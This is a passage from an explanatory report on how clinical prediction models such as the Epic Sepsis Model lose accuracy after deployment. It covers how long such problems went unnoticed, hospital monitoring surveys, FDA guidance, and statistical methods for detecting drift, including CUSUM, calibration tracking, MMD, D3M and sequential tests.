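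These losses are surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes, and prevented deaths may not account for all of them. Average specificity across all the retrainings fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when alerts prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, and only a further 0.07, to 0.41, when they prevented 50%. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as safe, so it changed 1% of the correctly cleared patients from survivors to deaths.

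If 10% of patients die and specificity is 0.60, preventing 5% of the correctly predicted deaths changes 4.5 outcomes per 1,000 patients, while neglect changes 5.4. Deaths from neglect especially reduce the model's measured specificity, because they occur in patients with low scores and the threshold must drop a long way to catch 90% of all deaths. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but the 5% results probably overstate the effect of successful treatment alone.

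A model can also distort the data used to train a different model. In a second simulation, the hospital used a model to predict kidney injury and later built one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. Preventing 5% of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted removed 18 of those deaths from the records, and preventing 50% removed 185. At 50%, the new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, and its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

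Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs, neither of which fully restored accuracy. One gave the model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction for the patient, but models came to rely too heavily on it. The other removed patients from the training data if staff had acted on an earlier prediction for them, which leaves fewer examples of the outcome. Both repairs require a record of which alerts changed a patient's care. Vaid recommended that health systems promptly start keeping this record, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

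### Ways to measure accuracy after launch

The most reliable way to measure a live model's accuracy is to withhold its alerts for randomly chosen patients and compare its predictions with their outcomes. Doctors still treat these patients as they see fit, but the model does not influence their decisions. Because the patients are chosen at random, the hospital does not need to know what else affects treatment.

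Withholding alerts can harm those patients. If the true PPV is about 40%, a hospital needs about 92 flagged patients without alerts to estimate it to within 10 percentage points either way. In the worked example, an alert prevents an event in one of every five flagged patients, so about 18 of the 92 would have events that alerts would have prevented. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alerts becomes hard to justify once they are part of standard care. That objection is strong if the alerts help patients, but hospitals often start using a model before anyone has established that its alerts help.

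Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some wards or clinicians get the model and others don't. Comparing patients' outcomes between the two groups can reveal that a model is harmful even when its AUROC looks good. But these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients or the model may have changed.

Running a model silently before launch avoids feedback, and staff lose no useful alerts because they have not started using them. This gives the hospital a clean baseline, but only for that period. Going back to silent running later means withholding the alerts from everyone. Wong and colleagues explain that the four health systems in the 2026 validation of the Epic Sepsis Model decided against running both versions silently at the same time because they depended on the models for clinical care.

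The causal correction doesn't require a hospital to withhold alerts, and the hospital may need to estimate the treatment's effect only once if that effect stays constant. However, the correction handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't work for models that keep updating their scores, such as Epic's. It seems most useful for checking whether a plausible treatment effect could explain a drop in accuracy.

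Simpler substitutes also have weaknesses. Death rates alone cannot show whether the model is bad, doctors are ignoring a good model, or doctors cannot treat the condition. If treatment is added to the model's inputs, the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk, because doctors treat the sickest patients. Researchers have also adapted cumulative-sum detectors to account for feedback, but Ansari and colleagues note that one of these becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more.

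### How much feedback could explain the Epic results

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUROC such as the one at Michigan Medicine could result from the model transferring poorly to a new setting or from its alerts helping patients. Counts from the 2021 validation by Wong and colleagues allow a test of the second explanation. The table assumes that every alert reached staff and that treatment then prevented a given share of the sepsis cases that flagged patients would otherwise have developed.

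| Share of flagged cases prevented | True sensitivity | True PPV | Sepsis rate without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 12% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 13% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 40% | 16% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 24% | 8.8% |

Even if the alerts had prevented half of these cases, the model would still have missed as many patients with sepsis as it caught. For the model's true sensitivity to be 60%, the alerts would have had to prevent two-thirds of them, about 1,720 cases in less than a year.

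The missed cases are stronger evidence because interpreting them requires no assumption about how well treatment worked. Sepsis developed in 5.4% of the stays without an alert, not far below the overall rate. No alert prompted treatment in those stays, so treatment feedback cannot explain why the model missed the sepsis cases among them.

The University of Michigan reported that accuracy fell to that of a coin toss when researchers used only scores from before treatment or testing. Feedback can't explain this drop either. The researchers compared early and late scores for the same patients with the same recorded outcomes, so any prevented cases were missing from both calculations.

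Version 1 also had a low PPV in the 2026 study, when nobody saw its scores. But staff were responding to version 2's alerts, which probably covered many of the same patients, so this test does not completely rule out feedback. The steady sepsis rates that Wong and colleagues reported after the switch do not rule it out either, because they show the effect of replacing one alert with another, not what the rate would have been without any alerts.

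Treatment feedback may also be weaker for sepsis than for outcomes such as death. Vaid and colleagues point out that treatment cannot undo a diagnosis that was already true when the model made its prediction. Ostermayer and colleagues found that half of the correct alerts in the Houston emergency departments they studied came after sepsis had begun, so treating those patients could not have turned the alerts into false alarms.

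Some feedback would even have made the model look better. An alert can prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can cause a patient whose organs are failing for another reason to be recorded as having sepsis.

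## How long poor performance went unnoticed

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was already scoring patients at Michigan Medicine in October 2018, but the first large independent test of its accuracy was not published until June 2021. The table compares this case with five others that have firm dates. The second column gives the earliest date at which published data show the problem, though it may have begun sooner.

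| Case | Problem began | First sign | Who noticed, and how | Published | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model v1, Michigan | Autumn 2018, with the first scores | Most sepsis cases missed | Researchers, by comparing stored scores with outcomes | June 2021 | Epic released v2 in 2022; Michigan switched in November 2024 |
| Epic Sepsis Model v1, Houston | Within weeks of launch in December 2022 | Missed cases and late alerts | Researchers, by comparing stored scores with outcomes | 2024 | Unknown |
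| Surge in sepsis alerts, Michigan | March 2020 | More alerts than nurses could handle | Nurses, who complained | 2021 | Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 |
| EuroSCORE, Britain and Ireland | 2001 or earlier | Fewer deaths than predicted | Researchers, from national surgery records | 2012 | New version in 2012 |
| Cancer mortality model, Pennsylvania | Spring 2020 | Fewer patients flagged | Researchers, by comparing results before and after | 2022 | Unknown |
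| Veterans' risk score | 2019 or 2020 | More false positives | Researchers, by applying the original formula to later years | 2025 | Unknown |

Only the surge in alerts led to action within weeks. It was also the only problem in the table that immediately added to the staff's work, and the nurses complained about the number of alerts rather than their accuracy. Missed cases are much harder for staff to notice, because when a patient develops sepsis without an alert, nothing on the screen shows that there should have been one. In Pennsylvania, the failing model prompted doctors less often than before, which busy clinics are unlikely to complain about.

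The table can include only problems that somebody measured and published. If a hospital never compared its model's scores with what happened to patients, any problem there is missing from the table and may still be going on. Typical delays are therefore probably longer than those in the table.

Delay can arise at three points: before anyone measures a model's accuracy, before the result becomes public, and before hospitals act on it.

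### Waiting for someone to measure

Michigan's researchers tested version 1 using scores that the software had stored and outcomes from the hospital's own records, so they did not need Epic's cooperation or any new data. Any other hospital running the model could have done the same within months of switching it on, if it had staff who could define sepsis consistently and do the analysis.

At least one health system checked the model's accuracy earlier, in a Colorado preprint that appeared in 2019, two years before the Michigan paper. The preprint does not seem to have slowed the model's spread. It came from a single regional health system and had not been peer reviewed, so other hospitals could easily overlook it or assume that their own patients were different.

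EuroSCORE shows that collecting outcomes does not guarantee that a problem is noticed promptly either. British and Irish heart surgeons recorded every operation and death in a national database, and by 2001 those records showed fewer deaths than the model predicted. The analysis of the whole decade was published in 2012. EuroSCORE's developers must have known of the problem earlier, because they published a new version that same year, after collecting data from 43 countries. Publication dates therefore show only the latest date by which somebody knew of a problem.

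### Waiting for the result to become public

The last hospital stay in the 2021 Michigan study ended in October 2019, 20 months before the paper appeared. In the 2026 study of version 2, analysis accounted for only a small part of the delay. The data were complete in September 2024 for Emory and March 2025 for Michigan, 17 months and nearly a year before the paper came out on 27 February 2026. Wong and colleagues ran their analyses in about four weeks, between 23 July and 19 August 2025.

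Hospitals that do not test their own models have to wait for a journal to publish results. While the 2026 paper was in preparation, hundreds of hospitals were using version 2 without any published multicentre test of it. The paper found that version 2 performed fairly well, but hospitals would have waited just as long to learn that it performed poorly.

The delay was longer for the Veterans Health Administration's risk score. Its December 2020 scores predicted events over the next 90 days, so the outcomes had occurred by the spring of 2021, but the study reporting the fall in positive predictive value did not appear until 2025.

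### Waiting for hospitals to act

Houston's county hospitals switched on version 1 in December 2022, nearly a year and a half after the Michigan paper came out and in the same year that Epic released version 2.

The four health systems in the 2026 study switched from version 1 to version 2 between August 2023 and November 2024. Michigan switched last, more than three years after its own researchers published a paper showing how poorly version 1 worked there. It had paused the alerts in 2020 but was using version 1 again by the time of the switch.

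Many organisations appear to have waited even longer, judging by figures that Epic gave Wong and colleagues. In August 2025, over four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1. The 95 organisations using version 2 had 731 hospitals, an average of nearly eight each. Epic did not say how many hospitals the version 1 organisations had, but if most were small, far fewer hospitals were using version 1 than version 2.

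Version 1's AUROC was as high as 0.84 at one of the four health systems in 2023–25, and a hospital that had measured a similar result could reasonably put off replacing it. Nobody has published how many of these organisations have measured its AUROC.

Switching the model off is also hard, because a hospital that stops using its alert has to find another way to screen patients for sepsis. International treatment guidelines strongly recommend this screening, and Wong and colleagues link the recommendation to the wide adoption of automated tools.

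### What hospitals report about their own checks

The main evidence on how often hospitals test their predictive models comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in 2025. They had answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that predicted risks for inpatients were more likely to evaluate their models than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up.

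The latest federal figures come from the 2024 survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 2,253 hospitals responded, 51% of those eligible, and that 71% used predictive models built into their record software. The hospitals using these models were asked what share had undergone evaluation "using data from your hospital or health system", with separate answers for accuracy, bias and "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The table shows the answers from 1,587 hospitals, with the "None" column calculated by subtraction.

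| | All or most models | Some or few | None | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | about 3% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | about 5% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | about 3% | 18% |

The brief's headline figure is that 79% of these hospitals evaluated or monitored models after launch, but this includes hospitals that did so for only a few models. The figure for all or most models is 58%. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also reports 58% for 2024 and leaves out hospitals that checked only a few. Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals checked accuracy in 2023, while the federal brief gives 80% for the same survey, probably because it again includes hospitals that checked only a few models. The brief's figure for all or most models that year was 63%.

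Almost one in five respondents answered "Don't know" when asked whether anyone checked the models after launch, about six times as many as said that nobody did. The survey goes to the hospital's chief executive, but the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, is meant to answer it.

Monitoring was less common at hospitals with fewer resources. Among independent hospitals, 38% checked all or most of their models after launch, compared with 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. The gap may partly reflect the wording of the question, since a hospital could count a check on data from anywhere in its health system. Such a check can miss a failure at one hospital. Lyons and colleagues found that Version 1's accuracy varied widely across nine hospitals in a network. A single figure for the whole network would have hidden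 the hospitals where the model was close to guessing.

These answers are weak evidence of how good the checks are, because the survey has no questions about how often a hospital repeats them, which outcome it uses or what it does with a bad result. Both a single look at the alerts a month after launch and a monthly analysis by statisticians count as "post-implementation evaluation". A hospital that checks six of its ten models can answer "most" even if its sepsis model is one of the four it doesn't check.

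A careful check can also give false reassurance. A hospital could have tested version 1 against diagnosis codes, or with scores from the whole stay, and found an AUROC above 0.8. It could then have truthfully reported that it had evaluated the model's accuracy on its own data, without learning that the model gave little useful warning.

The survey's figures for Epic's customers are another reason for caution. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using Epic's record software, the market leader, said they had evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models. A year later, more than half of the organisations using an Epic sepsis model were still on version 1. Those organisations may have been mainly small ones that did no checks, or they may have checked version 1 and been satisfied. But many of the evaluations may also have been too weak to reveal a problem.

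There is no newer figure on monitoring. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used the 2025 survey and found that 69% of hospitals had predictive models and 70% used AI to predict risks for inpatients. It reports which tools hospitals use and who built them, but not whether anyone evaluates them.

### Why nobody was obliged to look

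A survey by Chang and colleagues found that 80% of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 got at least some of them from the company that made their record software. Three-quarters of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter held four groups accountable. The survey does not show whether any of these groups had a deadline for producing results.

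The developer controls the original test data. Epic tested both versions of its sepsis model at three health systems and did not have to publish the results. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 video call with two Epic employees as their source for version 2's accuracy at Epic's test sites. By then, the model had been on sale for more than two years. Even complete test results would have given a buyer only part of the information it needed, because hospitals can refit version 2 to their own patients, and the refitted model differs from the one Epic tested.

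Secrecy explains at most part of the lack of testing. A hospital can compare scores with outcomes without knowing the formula, and Epic says customers could see version 1's full formula anyway. The division of responsibility seems to have been the larger problem. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, hospitals point to the vendors' certifications, and the clinician who signs the order remains accountable, usually without having seen how the model reaches its score. They add that monitoring after launch is rarely funded and even more rarely required.

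Abdelqader and colleagues also state that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, but they give no count to support this. Their claim fits poorly with the 58% of hospitals that report checking all or most of their models, though both can be true if many of the checks hospitals report were done only once rather than regularly.

The law allowed this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. In 2016, two years before Epic released version 1, Congress excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device, so the FDA's rules for devices do not apply to it. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, explains that software must meet four criteria to qualify for this exemption, one of which rules out programs that analyse medical images or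 signals.

Whether a sepsis score qualifies depends on how the FDA reads those criteria. The FDA issued final guidance in 2022, when version 1 of the score had been in use for four years, and revised that guidance on 6 January 2026. It now intends not to enforce its device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But it still oversees software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory matters, lists sepsis alerts among the FDA's examples of software that remains a device.

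The FDA's commissioner presented the revised guidance as a cut in unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. That seems right for sepsis alerts, but the guidance is a non-binding account of how the FDA interprets the law, and it does not direct hospitals to measure anything.

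Regulating a sepsis model as a medical device would not by itself ensure good evidence of how it performs at a particular hospital. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis of FDA-cleared AI devices, which found that most had been cleared on the basis of retrospective studies at a single site. The FDA also regulates device makers rather than the hospitals that use the devices, but the hospitals hold the records of outcomes needed to check a model.

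### The FDA's questions about monitoring

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and hospital infrastructure can degrade a model. It adds that developers evaluate many devices mainly by retrospective testing or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

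The FDA asked basic questions about which measures of safety and effectiveness people use, over what period, and with which data. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation, how to define and respond to a loss of performance, and how clinicians' use of a device changes its performance over time. It was especially interested in methods already in large-scale use with patients or health care workers. It also asked about obstacles and incentives, which matter because a hospital pays for monitoring and may learn only that it needs a new model.

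The FDA accepted comments until 1 December 2025. It said the document was neither draft nor final guidance and did not propose a policy change. The agency probably had no settled standard for monitoring, since it would otherwise have had little reason to ask these questions.

Later developments have not created a duty to monitor scores like Epic's. The January 2026 guidance concerns which software counts as a device. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that covers monitoring after launch, but only for devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper describes several possible approaches in which the amount of monitoring would depend on the risk. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper sets no current requirements. Comments are open until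 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments so far, with widely differing advice.

The FDA may issue more guidance soon. AI is among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Hospitals also face some pressure from the Joint Commission, which accredits many of them. In June 2026 it launched a certification for the responsible use of AI, which HIT Consultant (2026) describes as the first of its kind built for US health care organisations. Certification can reward hospitals that already monitor their models, but other hospitals can decline to apply.

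The FDA's 2025 questions were largely about change over time, so the details of any future rule will matter. If a model was poor from the start, as version 1 was at Michigan, a hospital that watched only for a decline from its own baseline could have used it for years without an alarm. To discover the problem, the hospital would also have had to compare that baseline with the accuracy Epic had reported.

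## Tests of methods for detecting decay

A hospital can look for decay by comparing a model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. This measures accuracy directly, but the hospital must wait up to 30 days to check a prediction of death within 30 days. The hospital can also monitor only the model's inputs and outputs, which gives results almost immediately but does not measure accuracy.

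### Control charts and cumulative sums

To build a control chart, a hospital records a measure, such as the monthly number of kidney injuries, over a period when the model works acceptably. It then draws limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average, plots each new month's value, and treats any point outside the limits as an alarm.

Suppose a model predicts 100 kidney injuries a month, and the actual number usually varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The chart's limits, set three standard deviations from 100, are 70 and 130. A sudden collapse in calibration would quickly push the monthly count outside them, but a small, lasting error could leave it inside them for years, because the chart treats each month separately.

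A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds the small errors together. For a model that may be overestimating risk, the update rule is:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + predicted − observed − *k*)

Here *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The table shows the rule applied over five months with *k* = 5 and *h* = 40.

| Month | Predicted | Observed | Predicted − observed − 5 | *S* |
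|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 85 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 100 | 88 | 7 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 15 | 35 |
| 5 | 100 | 84 | 11 | 46 (alarm) |

No monthly value came near the control chart's lower limit of 70, but the cumulative sum gave an alarm in the fifth month. Resetting *S* to zero whenever it would become negative stops a run of good months from delaying a later alarm. The last month in which *S* was zero also gives a rough date for the start of the problem.

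If the counts vary normally, a cumulative sum with these settings gives a false alarm about once in 28 years. It detects a lasting drop of 14 injuries a month after about five months on average. A control chart whose lower limit is set to give false alarms at the same rate would take about 11 months. A hospital can lower *h* to detect drops faster, but it will get more false alarms.

This cumulative sum compares outcomes with the model's own predictions, not with the hospital's early results, so it would also detect a model that was badly calibrated from the first day.

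### A running calibration curve

Monthly totals can hide errors that cancel out, for example when a model overestimates the risk of healthy patients and underestimates the risk of sick ones. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector that tracks calibration at every level of risk. It maintains a calibration curve, which shows how often the outcome occurs at each predicted risk, and updates the curve as outcomes arrive.

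The adjustment method is stochastic gradient descent, which moves the curve a small step towards each new outcome. In the simplest case, the curve has one adjustable constant on the log-odds scale, and the step is:

change in constant = step size × (outcome − current estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. With a step size of 0.05 and a current estimate of 20%, a patient without the event lowers the constant by 0.01, and a patient with the event raises it by 0.04. If 20% is correct, there are four patients without the event for each one with it, so the steps cancel out. If the true risk has dropped to 10%, downward steps outnumber upward ones nine to one, and the curve moves down.

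The gap between the curve and the model's predictions gives a running measure of miscalibration. The detector stores recent values of this measure in an adaptive window. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at different points and compares the two parts' averages each time. If the newer part is worse by more than chance would explain, the detector raises an alarm and discards the older values.

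Davis and colleagues report that the system accurately detected calibration drift in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, most of the data left in the window after an alarm came from after the drift began, so a hospital could use it to update the model. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team works, contrasts this approach with the common practice of updating on a fixed schedule, which research had found inefficient and sometimes harmful.

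An adaptive window also avoids having to choose one length in advance. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, explains that a short window follows rapid changes but may contain too few patients to refit a model, while a long window has enough patients but responds slowly. The researchers chose a window of the latest 2,000 patients.

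### Monitoring when clinicians act on the predictions

All of these methods can wrongly flag successful treatment as decay. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that a hospital therefore has to define in causal terms what it is monitoring, such as the risk a patient would have without extra treatment.

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) tested a cumulative sum that uses only patients who received standard care. These patients tend to have low predicted risks, increasingly so as doctors come to trust the model, so their overall event rate can fall even if the model stays equally accurate. The method therefore checks whether patients with the same predicted risk still have the same event rate. This works if doctors' choice of whom to treat depends only on the prediction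 and other recorded information. It also works if unrecorded information influences the choice, provided the resulting bias stays constant.

The method uses a limit that changes over time instead of a fixed limit *h*. It repeatedly simulates the outcomes that would occur if nothing had changed, and sets the limit so that the chance of any false alarm during the monitoring period stays at a chosen level, such as 10%. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, this worked when the baseline sample was large enough, but small baselines produced too many false alarms.

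They then simulated doctors who ignored the model, doctors who treated patients in proportion to predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change mainly affected high-risk patients, greater trust in the model substantially delayed the alarm, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the change was as large among low-risk patients, trust made little difference and may have made the alarm sound earlier. Trust therefore weakens this detector only for some kinds of change, but these include errors among the patients most likely to trigger an alert.

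Feng and colleagues also applied the method to stored records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A random forest trained on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with the chance of a false alarm set at 20%. The alarm came in late 2020. Judging by the chart, the change had begun in May, so detection took roughly half a year. The chance of a false alarm was high, but a real change is plausible because the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery.

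Monitoring raised no alarm for a second version of the model, which was retrained after every ten patients. However, the baseline for this test included several months after the suspected change, which weakens the evidence that retraining kept the model calibrated. The researchers had reserved 40% of the data for retraining, so collecting a baseline of 200 patients took from July 2019 until monitoring began in October 2020.

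Retraining can also make alarms less frequent. In a simulation with a small change, fewer than half of the runs gave an alarm when the model kept updating, often because the updates had already repaired its calibration. But updating does not guarantee good calibration. With one type of model that the researchers recalibrated at each update, 19% to 24% of runs gave an alarm even though the patients had not changed. The intended rate was 10%.

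### The Toronto pipeline

Monitoring a model without outcome labels avoids the wait for outcomes and the distortion that treatment causes in them. The Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results and transfusions, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

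The monitoring pipeline compares a reference group of patients with a newer group. It first reduces each patient's many inputs to the model's own output. It then applies a two-sample test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how similar patients within each group are to one another and how similar they are to patients in the other group:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

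The result is zero if the two groups have the same distribution of outputs. A value larger than chance would produce with samples of that size indicates a shift. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination because it was best at detecting artificial changes, such as random noise and swapped inputs. To follow changes over time, they ran the test on a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

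The pipeline detected a shift in patients under 65, which was larger the younger they were, and in patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals. It also detected a shift when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic hospitals, but not in the other direction. At one hospital it detected changes in the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots), though the paper is inconsistent about which changed in 2015 and which around 2018.

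It found no shift between men and women, and none when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test in February 2015. The new test may still have made the model less accurate, because a positive result could have come to indicate a different risk without changing the distribution of the model's outputs.

The pipeline also found no shift when it compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones. But with the 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling those weeks with quieter months probably diluted the change. A short window can find a brief shift, but daily testing creates more chances for false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 18 of a year's daily tests would be positive by chance, many of them in clusters because neighbouring windows share patients. The researchers used a 1% level to trigger updates, which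 would reduce the number to about four.

Some of the detected shifts coincided with large losses of accuracy in particular groups of patients. After the change in BNP testing, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases. The published margins of error, 0.04 and 0.02, come from training the network five times with different random starting points. They do not account for the number of patients in each group, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

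Subasri and colleagues also tested updating the model whenever the pipeline detected a shift. They report that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. That increase is implausibly large. Because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, but its AUROC was between about 0.75 and 0.87 across diagnostic groups in patients from 2019 and 2020. Updating may well have helped, but 0.44 is not a reliable estimate of the improvement.

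### Why changed inputs and lost accuracy can occur separately

A label-free test checks for a change in the data, which may or may not affect accuracy. In the invented example below, a model gives each of 1,000 patients a predicted risk of either 30% or 5%. In the second column, more high-risk patients arrive. In the third, the patients' data look the same as before, but their relation to the outcome has changed.

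| | Before | More high-risk patients | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 30% | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Events among them | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 5% | 800 | 600 | 800 |
| Events among them | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

A test of the model's outputs would readily flag the second column, although the predictions there remain perfectly calibrated and the AUROC is slightly higher. The same test would find nothing in the third column, where the model is now little better than chance. A cumulative sum of monthly event totals would also miss this problem, because the total number of events is unchanged at 100. A running calibration curve would reveal it, because only 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% now have the event.

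In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give new clinical guidelines as an example of the third kind of change, because new guidelines can change the diagnosis doctors give for the same patient data. They also warn that a single extreme laboratory value or unreadable image can cause a confident but wrong prediction. Tests that compare whole groups of patients are unlikely to detect one such case.

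### Disagreement between plausible models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method intended to reduce false alarms from harmless shifts. D3M relies on disagreement among the many slightly different models that a set of training data usually supports. These models mostly agree about patients like those in the training data and may disagree about unfamiliar ones, so more disagreement suggests that the deployed model may be less reliable.

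The method has three steps:

- **Train.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of one fixed setting. The average over this range gives the deployed model's prediction.
- **Calibrate.** The developer draws many batches of patients from held-out data similar to the training data. For each batch, the program samples alternative predictions from the plausible settings and records the highest share of patients for whom any one sample disagrees with the deployed model.
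- **Deploy.** The hospital calculates the same figure for each new batch. It gives an alarm if the figure is higher than in, say, 90% of the calibration batches.

If the sampled model that disagreed most often with the deployed model did so on 9 of 50 new patients, the highest disagreement rate would be 18%. The method would raise an alarm if 90% of the calibration batches had a lower rate. The hospital does not need to keep the training data or know any outcomes.

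Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records and microscope slides of lymph nodes, using new data from hospitals where the model was known to perform worse. The table shows how often four methods raised an alarm. The tests allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, so a detection rate near 10% is no better than chance.

| Detection rate | Heart, 10 patients | Heart, 20 | Heart, 50 | Slides, 10 images | Slides, 20 | Slides, 50 |
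|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 24% | 57% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Classifier trained to tell old data from new | 15% | 51% | 98% | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Comparison of model outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% | 16% | 38% | 87% |

Both disagreement methods did well on the slides, even with ten images. On the heart records, D3M's detection rate with 50 patients was erratic, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, and the classifier did much better. D3M's main advantage over Detectron is that it can check each batch without the original training data or further training.

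These tests compare hospitals, so they concern poor transportability. To study changes over time, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on internal-medicine records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tracked its accuracy in half-year periods. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M gave few alarms, while the other methods gave more. To create a harmful shift, the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients. D3M and the other methods all detected the resulting loss of accuracy.

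The hospital tests therefore show that D3M can ignore a harmless change over time and detect an artificial change in patients' ages, but they do not include a harmful change that arose over time. D3M also cannot solve the problem in the third column of the earlier table. Disagreement depends only on the inputs and the stored model, so it stays the same if the same kinds of patients begin to have different outcomes. The method's mathematical guarantees assume that such changes are limited.

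### Tests with guaranteed error rates

Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests a stable model every month at the 5% level, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should use tests with known error rates instead of occasional manual checks.

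One type of sequential test controls the chance of a false alarm however often the hospital looks at the result. Suppose a model gives each patient a 20% risk, and the hospital wants to know whether the true risk has risen to 30%. It starts with an evidence score of 1. After each patient with the event, it multiplies the score by 0.30 / 0.20, or 1.5. After each patient without the event, it multiplies by 0.70 / 0.80, or 0.875. If the true risk is still 20%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

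0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1

If the true risk is still 20%, the score may rise by luck, but the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A hospital that gives an alarm at 20 can therefore check after every patient and still keep the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5% or less. If the true risk has risen to 30%, the score reaches 20 after a little over 100 patients on average. The 5% limit assumes that the 20% risk was correct to begin with and that each patient's risk does not depend on what happened to earlier patients.

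Dolin and colleagues recommend related methods for hospitals that run many monitors at once. They also separate two questions that hospitals can confuse when they monitor without labels. One test checks whether the data have changed. If they have, a second checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than an amount τ that the hospital considers clinically important. A harmless change in patients could then prompt an investigation without counting as evidence of decay.

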